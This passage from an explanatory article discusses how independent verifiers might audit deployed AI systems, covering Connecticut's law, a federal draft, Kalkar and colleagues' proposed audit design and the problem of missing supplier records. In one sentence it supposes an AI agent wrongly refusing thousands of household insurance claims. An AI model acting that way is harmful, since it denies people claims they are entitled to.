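In Connecticut, a company whose system has passed verification can use that as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This encourages companies to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient approved verifier. The federal draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since few small organisations would risk being sued over a disaster they failed to predict. But it would also protect careless verifiers, so the licensing body would have to punish poor work quickly.

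Kalkar and colleagues object most strongly to the concentration on catastrophes. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of, for example, an attack that killed at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage. An agent that wrongly refused thousands of household claims would not meet that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine deployed systems as well, if the possible harm is serious enough and existing regulators can't do the job. They work for organisations that evaluate AI and would get more work under the proposal, but the harms they describe are more common than catastrophes.

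Under their design, a verifier would record its test plan in advance. An oversight body would decide whether the verifier's requests for information were reasonable, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. The company would receive the full report and could fix faults before a retest, while the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. As in Kim and colleagues' method, the verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

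Missing records may be the biggest obstacle for companies that deploy AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside software company for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't provide it completely or on time, and this hurt later audits. The insurer would have the same problem if an evaluator asked how its supplier had changed the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share such information with verifiers. Until it does, the insurer can ask its supplier to agree by contract to answer an outside evaluator's questions, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get this.
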